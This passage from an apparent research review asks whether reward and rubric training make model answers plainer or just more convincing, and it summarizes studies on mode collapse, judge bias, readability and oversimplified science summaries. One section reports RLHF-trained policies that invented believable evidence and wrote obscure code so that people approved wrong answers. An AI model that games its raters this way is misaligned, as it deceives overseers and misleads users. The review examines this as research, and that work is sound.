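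The policy can learn to exploit these protections too. The fluency score relies partly on a fixed language model, and Laban and colleagues found that a policy could exploit such a model's flaws, for example by changing capitalization. So they added a second model that learns during training to tell the policy's text from real paragraphs. The full system performed well on standard measures of simplification, and they also tested it with human readers, which few studies of this kind do.

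In text simplification, the original text shows what the new version should contain, but a question, such as one about exercise, comes with no such text. A developer could use an expert's reference answer instead, but a good reply may include other facts or leave some out. A rubric that copied the salience score directly would then penalize an answer for omitting details the person didn't need.

### The missing comparison

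None of these studies trained the same model with and without a plain-language criterion while keeping the other criteria the same and checking the answers for accuracy. Health-SCORE and the DPO experiment each replaced entire sets of criteria at once. The caregiver study revised answers without training a model. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* comes closest, because its models started from the same point and differed only in the reward, but they rewrote texts that already contained the facts.

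The central claim is that a plain-language criterion in a rubric makes a model's answers simpler, whether or not they are correct. That claim therefore remains untested. The simplification experiments make it plausible that a strong enough reward would do this, but they don't show that a criterion worth a tenth of a rubric would. Health-SCORE is the only rubric here that included such a criterion in reinforcement learning, and its reported results cover length and communication scores, not word difficulty.

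## Familiar wording as a separate explanation

Reward training may also lead a model to keep choosing its most probable phrases, which readers could mistake for plain language. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example in which a model, asked five times for a joke about cars, gave the same one each time, about a car that got a flat tire from a fork in the road. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

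### How a taste for the familiar sharpens a model's choices

Zhang and colleagues trace mode collapse partly to the people who compare answers for reward training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better to them. If raters share this tendency, the reward model will too. Zhang and colleagues call it typicality bias and add it to the reward as a separate term:

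reward = usefulness + α × ln p(answer)

Here p is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, and "usefulness" stands for everything the reward should measure. α sets the strength of the bias. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets a higher reward.

Training then looks for new probabilities, q, that give a high average reward without moving too far from p. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. The best possible solution to this problem has a known form, in which the symbol ∝ means "proportional to":

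q(answer) ∝ p(answer) × e^(reward / β)

Substituting the first formula into the second splits the exponential into two factors. One of them, e^(α ln p / β), is the same as p^(α/β), so it combines with the p already there:

q(answer) ∝ p(answer)^(1 + α/β) × e^(usefulness / β)

For equally useful answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out. This leaves the starting probability raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already most likely.

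Suppose the starting model can complete "Regular exercise…" in three equally useful ways, with the invented probabilities below. If α equals β, the power is 2, so each probability is squared. The squares add up to 0.46, and dividing each square by that total gives the new probabilities.

| Completion | Flesch–Kincaid grade of the sentence | Before | Squared | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays a crucial role in cardiovascular health | 12.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
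| keeps your heart healthy | 8.4 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| does your heart good | 6.4 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The most familiar completion rises from 60% to 78%, although it is no more useful than the others. With a weaker penalty, such as β equal to one fifth of α, it would reach 98%.

In this example, sharpening raises the average grade from 10.9 to 11.8 because the most familiar completion is also the hardest to read. If the first and third completions swapped probabilities, sharpening would lower the average from 7.6 to 6.9. Sharpening makes wording plainer only where the starting model already assigns higher probability to plain wording.

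### Evidence for the familiarity term

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more predictable answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They measured predictability using probabilities from two base models, which had learned only to predict text. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating.

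In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. These figures are weaker evidence about human raters because the pairs were not matched for correctness and GPT-4 made the choices in one dataset. In Skywork, another of the four, annotators also slightly favored jargon, so preferences for familiar text and for technical terms can exist in the same data.

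The HelpSteer result doesn't show that familiarity itself caused the higher ratings. The matched pairs could still differ in coherence or length, and a confused answer is often both harder to predict and less helpful.

The effect on a single phrase may also be much smaller than the example suggests. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimates of α use the average per token. In an answer of 200 tokens, changing one phrase barely changes that average. With α at 0.57 and β at an illustrative 0.1, the power that applies to the phrase is 1 + 0.57 / (0.1 × 200), or about 1.03. The first completion would then rise only from 60% to 61%. The bias would more strongly affect a one-line joke, or a choice between two answers that differ in familiarity throughout.

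Preference data may not be the only cause of mode collapse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes a related failure to instruction tuning. When the task was to choose evenly among several options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models have the opposite problem, with outputs that vary more than the human text they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct both problems.

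### Judges and low-perplexity text

In rubric training, a preference for familiar text could also come from the judge. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for this preference using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two answers and a human vote. They calculated each answer's perplexity under the judge model, which is lower for text the model predicts more easily. They then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with the human votes in each group.

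Four of the six judges in this test favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and their pattern was similar whether or not they had written one of the answers. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up also favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that a judge that seems to favor its own writing may really be favoring familiar text.

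GPT-4 favored its own answers most. It agreed with the voters in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% where they preferred the other one. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they couldn't test whether familiarity explains this.

The answers in each pair also differed in content, so perplexity may be correlated with something else that affects judges' preferences more than voters'. Random variation in individual votes could also make voters look less sensitive to perplexity than they are.

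### Following two model families through training

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes that model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, and then DPO. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Together, the models from all stages wrote 1,389 very short stories from ten prompts.

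The measure of predictability is a surprise score. Another model reads the story, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next:

surprise = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower score means a more predictable story. The researchers gave the reading model the writing prompt first, because otherwise it has nothing to predict the opening words from, which makes short stories look unpredictable. Without the prompt, the one-word story "Silence" scored 6.2. For the scores in the table, the reading model was the other family's base model.

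| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.915 | 2.105 |
| After SFT | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower |
| After DPO | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower |
| After the final stage | 7.7% lower | (no further stage) |

For Zephyr's stories, the typical probability of each token (its geometric mean) rose from about 12% to 21% after SFT.

The timing does not fit typicality bias well. Almost the entire drop came with SFT, before the models had learned from any preference pairs, and DPO slightly reversed it. DPO did make the stories more predictable for each family's own trained model, so it may have strengthened a style specific to each family that is no easier for outside models to predict. Preference data could still have contributed indirectly if other preference-trained models had written some of the SFT examples.

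### How little the judges moved

Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each story as the better one, averaged over both display orders, and fitted this equation:

probability of choosing story x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held constant.

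Before interpreting b, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether the models could judge stories at all. Each model had to choose between a story and the same words in random order, and it passed if it chose the real story in at least 80% of 60 pairs. All seven models passed when asked which text was "better", scoring 88% to 100%. When asked which was "more creative", both base models passed but all five trained models failed, and Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The main conclusion therefore relies on the "better" question.

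OLMo-2's b went from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 in the final one. The stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so this change amounts to about half a percentage point (0.012 × 0.40). Zephyr's b rose from +0.024 to +0.076, a shift away from predictable stories.

With only ten prompts, the true change could be larger than estimated. The researchers resampled the prompts 5,000 times and refitted the equation for the base and trained judges each time. This gave a 95% upper bound on how far training had moved each judge toward predictable stories. The highest bound was 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs with an unusually large difference in surprise. The data therefore rule out a large shift, but training could still have roughly doubled OLMo-2's initial preference for predictable stories.

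This doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who compared judges with people rather than with earlier versions of the same judges. A preference for familiar text could exist before post-training, and OLMo-2's base model was the only judge whose preference for predictable stories was statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment used small models and fiction, so a large judge that scores medical answers against a rubric could behave differently.

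### Why predictability and quality stayed entangled

Each pair contained stories from two different training stages, so the more predictable story usually came from the later stage. When the researchers adjusted for stage, some of the slopes changed sign. They needed pairs from one model that differed in predictability but not quality, and tried three ways of getting them from Zephyr's final model.

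Asking for an improbable story produced a less predictable one in only 11 of 29 pairs. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, worked in 19 of 20 pairs but damaged some of the stories. In one, a river that had not existed for centuries was both shown on a map and missing from it. Selecting ordinary stories that happened to be less predictable produced a smaller difference, and some of those stories were incoherent too.

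The two researchers read four pairs from each of the last two methods without knowing which story in each pair was the less predictable one, and scored every story for coherence from 1 to 5. They had decided in advance that each less predictable story must score at least 3, with a median of at least 4. Both sets failed, so the researchers did not give these pairs to any judge.

The researchers themselves preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. A judge that prefers predictable text may therefore be recognizing better stories rather than showing a scoring bias.

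### Familiar words that are not plain

Many words that post-trained models favor are uncommon in human writing. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that had spread rapidly through biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. "Delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

They also measured how surprising two versions of Llama 2 found human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them:

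| Abstracts | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2 chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's abstracts were no more predictable than human ones to the base model, but clearly more predictable to the chat model. (The paper defines its measure differently from the surprise score above, so the numbers aren't comparable.) Wording can therefore be familiar to post-trained models without being typical of base models' training text. Typicality bias, as Zhang and colleagues define it, concerns only how typical the wording is of that training text.

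A later experiment shows the change in vocabulary within one model family. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the instruction-tuned version's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

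Sharpening doesn't easily explain such increases, because it usually makes rare wording rarer, as it did with the third completion in the exercise example. It can make a rare word more common in sentences where that word is already the most probable choice, but an increase of more than eightyfold suggests that something in post-training favored the word itself.

Human raters may have contributed. Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of abstracts of similar length, and people chose the one with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. Training can amplify a slight preference like this. The preference doesn't account for every word, since people chose the version with more of these words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced".

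Character names can also be common in model output but unfamiliar to readers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) analyzed nearly 45,000 stories from 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. With ordinary prompts, two randomly chosen characters had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. A model can easily predict "Elara" in such a story, but few readers will have met anyone with that name.

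### Denser grammar

Instruction-tuned models also often use less plain grammar than people do. Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared human texts with continuations by several models. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "improvement" from "improve") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses, such as "reducing the risk of stroke", 2 to 5 times as often. The published version of *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models differed from people more than base models did.

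Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, reached a similar result with 16 models. Most shifted English texts from a conversational style toward an informational one, and the base version of Llama 3.1 stayed closest to human style overall. But most models also made the prose less abstract by the study's measure, so not every change made the text harder to read. GPT-3.5 also wrote quite differently when given ChatGPT's long standard instructions instead of a short request to continue the text, so training can't account for the whole style.

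Shorter text can be harder to read. When models rewrote people's arguments in *CLEAR* (2025), the texts and their sentences generally got shorter, but the words got longer and reading ease fell.

Some familiar phrases are made of plain words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection of model-written text and 870 times in the human-written collection. A readability formula would rate every word of that phrase as easy, however often a model repeated it.

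Judges may reward wording because it is familiar or sounds technical. In Park, Jwa and colleagues' *OffsetBias* (2024), judges' errors included choosing well-known content over an answer that followed the instructions, and giving extra credit to complex terminology. A phrase like "plays a crucial role in cardiovascular health" could benefit from both tendencies, since it is a stock expression that also sounds technical.

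## When simpler wording helps the reader and when it misleads

The case for rewarding plain wording is that readers understand plain text better and that understanding is part of what an answer is for. If both are true, it is reasonable to reward a plain answer more than a technical one, even when they contain the same facts.

Few people would dispute the second premise for an ordinary question. A patient who asks whether she can take two medicines together can't act on an accurate reply that she doesn't understand. But a reply that leaves her sure of something false is also a bad one, however easy it is to read. The premise also applies only to answers that people read in order to understand something, and not, for example, to code, which mainly has to work.

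Experiments can test the first premise, which is a claim about readers. Even if it holds on average, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a reward applies to each answer separately. Plain wording deserves extra reward only when it keeps what the reader needs and helps that reader.

### Testing what readers understand

Court opinions are a good test because most people find them hard to read. Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Legalese*, had GPT-4 summarize 15 well-known US Supreme Court decisions at a seventh-grade reading level. They recruited 120 people to read about five cases each, and for each case randomly assigned them either GPT-4's summary or a short one by legal professionals. GPT-4's summaries had a Flesch Reading Ease score of about 65, and the professionals' about 30.

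Nearly everyone could name the area of law, whichever summary they read. The simple summaries helped with a harder question, which side the court had favored. About 80% of their readers answered correctly, roughly 11 percentage points more than readers of the professional summaries. The question had only two possible answers, so half of those who didn't know would have guessed right. Allowing for this,

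share who knew = 2 × share who answered correctly − 1

The share who knew the outcome therefore rose from about 38% to 60%, a larger improvement than the raw scores suggest.

Plain wording may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also told GPT-4 to define legal terms and to persuade the reader that the court was right. A persuasive summary makes it easier to tell which side won, even if its sentences are no simpler.

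Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at Google, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini models, or both. The 31 texts included biomedical papers, legal documents, news and literature. The researchers excluded anyone with a background in the subject. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

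Readers of the original texts answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for readers of the simplified texts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.6 to 6.3 points. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical papers but much smaller for finance (5.5), technology (3.8) and law (3.5). People who couldn't look back at the text scored lower overall, but simplification still raised their scores by about 4 points.

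Studies of contracts come closer to isolating the effect of wording. In *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson found that contracts use rare words and place one clause in the middle of another far more often than ordinary English does. They then gave people contract excerpts with these features and plainer versions of the same content. Readers understood and remembered the plainer versions better, and the interrupting clauses harmed memory the most.

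Laban and colleagues tested their simplification system, Keep it Simple, in a different way. Laban and colleagues had people read news articles and answer questions until every answer was right, then measured the time and the number of attempts. The 244 completed tasks gave these averages:

| Version | Time (seconds) | Attempts | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174.0 | 4.23 | 1.00 |
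| Simplified by professional editors | 163.3 | 5.10 | 1.08 |
| Simplified by Keep it Simple | 142.6 | 4.10 | 0.87 |

Readers of the system's versions finished 18% sooner with about as many attempts, but those versions were also 13% shorter. If reading and answering take time in proportion to length, the shorter text alone would account for about 23 of the 31 seconds saved, leaving about 8 for simpler wording. The editors' versions did best by this calculation, because people finished them sooner even though they were longer.

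The first premise therefore holds for many readers, but not for all. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, gave native English speakers original newspaper passages or versions that human writers had simplified for language learners. The speakers answered 78.3% of questions correctly after reading the originals and 77.2% after reading the simplified versions. People who already understand a text have little to gain from a plainer one. Guidroz and colleagues found a related pattern, in which simplification tended to help most on the questions that readers of the original most often got wrong.

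### What the simpler version leaves out

Agrawal and Carpuat mainly wanted to find out whether automatic simplification preserves meaning. They tested nine systems on 60 passages with 112 participants. Each passage had three questions, with an option to say that the passage did not answer the question. The table shows the human-written versions and three of the nine systems.

| Version | Words per passage | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Correct answers (%) |
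|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 137 | 10.5 | 78.3 |
| Simplified by people | 118 | 7.4 | 77.2 |
| MUSS, trained on paired examples | 127 | 7.0 | 76.1 |
| ChatGPT | 123 | 10.5 | 74.4 |
| Keep it Simple | 74 | 9.1 | 20.5 |

With 180 questions per version, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. MUSS therefore seems to have lowered the reading grade by more than three years without losing much that the questions tested. Keep it Simple also lowered the grade, but readers of its version could answer only a fifth of the questions.

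That result seems to conflict with the faster reading in Laban and colleagues' test, probably because the system deleted more text here. It kept only 54% of the original length, compared with 87% in their test, and fell below the 60% minimum in its own reward.

Agrawal and Carpuat stress that readers marked at least 14% of questions as unanswerable even with the best system. But readers also marked 12% to 14% as unanswerable with the human-written texts, so most of that 14% is little evidence of lost meaning. With Keep it Simple, readers marked 64% as unanswerable.

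Smaller changes of meaning are harder to catch. In Guidroz and colleagues' experiment, scores rose most, by 38 points, on a question about a passage on a lung disease. The simplified passage is longer than the original because it explains "emphysema" and "fibrosis", and it clearly helped people answer. But it also replaces "increasingly recognized" with a claim that the disease is becoming more common, when doctors may simply have become better at diagnosing it. No question covered this change, so the error had no effect on the scores.

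The researchers had tried to prevent such errors. They improved Gemini's instructions automatically over 824 rounds, scoring each set of instructions by

score = average readability rating − average penalty for changed meaning

The readability rating runs from 1 to 10. Each invented false claim has a weight of 4 and each lost nuance a weight of 2, and the sum of the weights is divided by 10. As the paper describes this calculation, one extra point of readability could offset five lost nuances or two and a half false claims, a trade-off also found in weighted rubrics.

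### When the qualification disappears

Research findings usually apply to particular people under particular conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined whether models keep those limits. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. A summary counted as generalized if it did any of three things:

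- made a claim about a whole category, as in "statins reduce heart attacks", with no word such as "some" or "most";
- described a past result in the present tense;
- turned a finding into a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. Depending on the instructions, 76 to 93 of the summaries by LLaMA 3.3 contained one, as did 65 to 80 of those by ChatGPT-4o and 46 to 87 of those by DeepSeek. The summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, although the count for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 40. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion.

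Condensing a study doesn't have to broaden its conclusions. When experts summarized medical articles for a journal's digest, they showed no statistically significant tendency to generalize more than the articles did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

The researchers asked for summaries, not for plain language, and didn't measure reading difficulty or judge whether the broader claims were true. So the results show that models often drop the limits on findings when they summarize science, but not that plain wording causes this. One of their examples, from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, helps explain how a reward for plain wording could encourage the same mistake. The first row below shortens the trial's conclusion, and the other two are invented simplifications. The reading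 grades count each number as the words a reader would say aloud.

| Version | Words | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly dulaglutide was superior to placebo for glycemic control over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes. | 18 | 15.0 |
| Over 26 weeks, young people with type 2 diabetes had better blood sugar control on weekly dulaglutide than on a dummy drug. | 22 | 12.8 |
| Dulaglutide controls blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. | 11 | 10.2 |

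The second version is faithful because it replaces the technical terms but keeps the time limit and the comparison. The third drops both, so a parent could take it to mean that the drug is known to work for years, or that it brings blood sugar fully under control. Yet the third version has the lowest grade and half as many words as the second. Replacing the jargon lowered the grade by 2.2, and dropping the conditions lowered it by another 2.7. A reward based on a readability formula would therefore rise more from dropping the conditions than from replacing the jargon. LLaMA 3.3's real summary went further and called the drug "effective and safe", though the original conclusion made no general claim about safety.

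The people plain language is meant to help may be the most likely to misread a sentence like the third. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research findings to 192 people without a graduate degree and 240 with one. Each finding appeared as an unqualified general claim, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Laypeople judged the unqualified claims more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. A scientist might read "dulaglutide controls blood sugar" as shorthand for a trial result, while a parent might take it literally.

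ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated the unqualified claims even higher than laypeople did. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the models rated single sentences and weren't scoring answers for training. But a judge that rates an unqualified claim as more credible is unlikely to lower an answer's score for dropping the qualification.

### Why readers may not notice

A reader who sees only the third version has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters said that a generalization can seem harmless or even helpful until someone realizes it has changed the meaning. People may also be less likely to check text that is easy to read.

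Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. It affects what people think of an author as well as whether they believe a claim. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) replaced words in university application essays with longer synonyms, which made readers less willing to admit the applicants. In related experiments, needlessly complex wording made authors seem less intelligent. This fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people usually prefer the version without jargon.

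Oppenheimer also found that readers judged an author less intelligent when the text was in a hard-to-read typeface. A typeface has no bearing on what the author knows, so the readers were responding partly to the effort of reading. When the cause of the difficulty was obvious, such as a printer low on toner, they overcorrected and judged the author more favorably. People who compare answers for a reward model may therefore favor plain wording partly because it feels easy to read, even when it hasn't helped them understand.

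Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues studied how this feeling affects readers of science, and their result is known as the easiness effect. In *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), laypeople agreed more with claims in easy texts than in difficult ones and relied more on their own judgment of them. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), readers of articles written for the public felt less need to consult an expert than readers of articles written for specialists. Greater agreement is welcome when the claims are true, but an easy text can also make readers more likely to agree with a false claim and less inclined to ask an expert about it.

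Guidroz and colleagues' figures suggest that confidence can rise without better understanding. On a scale from −2 to 2, readers of simplified texts were 0.24 points more confident in their answers and found the task 0.33 points easier. Confidence rose significantly in biology and in literature and philosophy, two areas for which the paper reports no gain in accuracy. If each area is weighted by its number of readers, the overall accuracy gain of 3.9 points and the gains reported for the other four areas imply that accuracy in these two fell by about 2 points on average, though that fall could be due to chance.

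Readers' ratings of a text also don't always reflect how well they understood it. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people gave similar ratings to health summaries written by language models and by humans, but understood the human-written ones better. A reward based on those ratings would have been about the same for both kinds of summary.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people often use a feeling of clarity to decide when they have thought about something enough, since nobody has time to investigate everything. This feeling is the sense that the pieces fit together and that one could explain them to someone else. Relying on it usually works, because real understanding produces the same feeling. But anything that produces the feeling without the understanding can lead people to stop inquiring before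 they reach the evidence that would expose their mistake. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which explain everything too neatly, and institutional scores that reduce a complicated matter to a number.

Nguyen is mainly concerned with people and institutions that gain from false clarity. Reward training could unintentionally have a similar effect if raters approve answers once they feel they have understood. Dense prose can also end an inquiry, since many readers give up on it, but those readers usually know that they haven't understood.

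Raters may be especially open to such influences when they have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people who rate answers often form a preference on the spot, and that their choices can then vary with surface wording. In an analysis of existing ratings, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That result concerns judgments of harm, where opinions are often unsettled. The researchers expect preferences to be more stable when one answer is clearly better, so the problem should be greatest when two answers differ mainly in style.

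### More convincing, but no more correct?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a language model according to what people have approved, usually through a reward model. If people approve answers for reasons other than accuracy, this training could teach the model to convince them without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

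In two of the three experiments, the language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer. In the third, it wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people who check programs tend to try simple cases. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training (%) | Wrong answers approved after training (%) |
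|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The policies answered correctly barely more often than before. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the policies' wrong answers misled people far less often.

The question-answering policies persuaded people by inventing more believable evidence and arguing more consistently for wrong answers, not by writing more simply. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. People could no longer follow the code, so they relied on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

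Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to repeat part of this work and reached a different conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They report that the original code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, although the stories averaged around 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question, so the policy usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model couldn't recognize a right answer either, because its input didn't include the story at all.

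They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, while the fall in accuracy seems to have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

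Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the tests with human judges or either of the other two experiments. But they found that the programming task had a limit of 384 tokens, which cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and also applied to the policy's programs. That limit may have encouraged dense code, so the hard-to-read programs don't necessarily reflect anything the policy learned about its judges.

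The original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, because people who rate answers often can't check everything. In their own test, a person would have to read well over 1,000 words a minute, several times normal reading speed, to finish a 5,000-token story in three minutes. But a policy that summarizes or discusses a document is normally given the whole document. The experiments are therefore best read as evidence about training in which neither the policy nor the scorer has the facts, so an answer can earn a higher reward only by being more persuasive.

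Rubric training is usually less extreme, because the criteria give the judge some of the facts. But a claim that no criterion covers can still pass unchecked. The policy then learns plain or technical wording, depending on which makes its judge more likely to accept the claim, and many judges give technical wording more credit than people do.

### Clear to one reader, vague to another

A simplification can be true and easy to understand but still too vague for the person who asked. Suppose a blood test shows an estimated kidney filtration rate of 42, where healthy young adults usually have 90 or more. "Your kidneys are filtering your blood less well than they should" is clear to most patients, but a doctor choosing a drug dose needs the number, because the dose may depend on it.

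Similar problems arise among scientists. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from several scientific and technical fields compared summaries with versions simplified by a language model. They found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments. But the study also warns that replacing terms such as "NP-hard" with everyday phrases can make a summary less precise. "NP-hard" has an exact definition in computer science, whereas "very hard to solve" could just mean that nobody has solved the problem yet. The everyday phrase may be enough for a biologist, but a computer scientist would need to know which meaning was intended.

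Simpler writing can help experts too. In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson found that lawyers understood and remembered contracts better when they were written in a simpler style, and considered them just as enforceable. Technical terms can give experts information they need, but interrupting one clause with another rarely does. Shorter, more direct sentences may therefore help almost everyone, while the right vocabulary depends much more on the reader.

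A person's profession doesn't always tell you which vocabulary to use. Chan and colleagues point out that a newly diagnosed patient may need basic terms explained, while someone who has had the disease for years wants details about treatment. They surveyed people without medical training and found that about 83% were familiar with depression but only 6% with nephritis, an inflammation of the kidneys. The same person might therefore want plain explanations in one conversation but not need them in the next.

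The researchers also tested whether adapting summaries to the reader helps. Fifty participants read summaries of three studies that experts had written for the public. For three other studies, they questioned a chatbot and then read a summary based on their questions. Participants understood the adapted summaries better and rated them higher. But they always read these last and had already learned something from the chatbot, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the wording. Adapting the summaries also increased the risk of inventing facts and confirming what the reader already believed.

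An answer can sometimes serve both audiences, for example by giving the filtration rate of 42 and then explaining what it means. The explanation makes the answer longer, so a criterion for brevity would lower its score.

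## Tests that separate a clarity preference from a scoring artefact

A developer who suspects a scoring artefact needs several tests to find out how much the score depends on wording, where that dependence comes from, and whether the wording helps the people who will read the answers. Most of the tests below need only a scorer (a judge or reward model) and some answers to score, but one requires retraining the policy and another requires human readers.

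### Rewriting each answer twice

The simplest test compares the average scores of plain and technical answers in an existing collection. But the two groups may also differ in accuracy or length, and the effects of those differences would be mistaken for effects of wording. Having a language model rewrite each answer in the other style keeps most of the content the same, but the model also makes unrequested changes.

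*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses film reviews to show the problem. It measures how a reward model's score changes with whether a review begins with a vowel, which should not matter. One review began with "It", was full of typing errors and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to begin with "It" again. This version also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero.

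To measure the effect of plain wording on a technical answer, a researcher would

1. have a language model rewrite the answer in plain words and change nothing else;
2. have the model rewrite that plain version in technical words;
3. calculate the effect as the score of the plain rewrite minus the score of the technical rewrite.

For a plain original, the researcher repeats the same steps with the two styles swapped, and again subtracts the technical rewrite's score from the plain rewrite's score. The average difference over all the answers is the estimated effect. The language model writes both versions in each comparison, so its tendency to tidy text affects both.

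The correction can be large. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen forum answers, each with two rewrites that change its length, and the scores that a reward model, ArmoRM, gave to all three versions. If we compare each original with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. If we compare the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher in five cases and lower in three, and the average difference is 0.002. Eight answers are too few to tell us much about ArmoRM, but they show how a rewriter's tidying can look like a preference for length.

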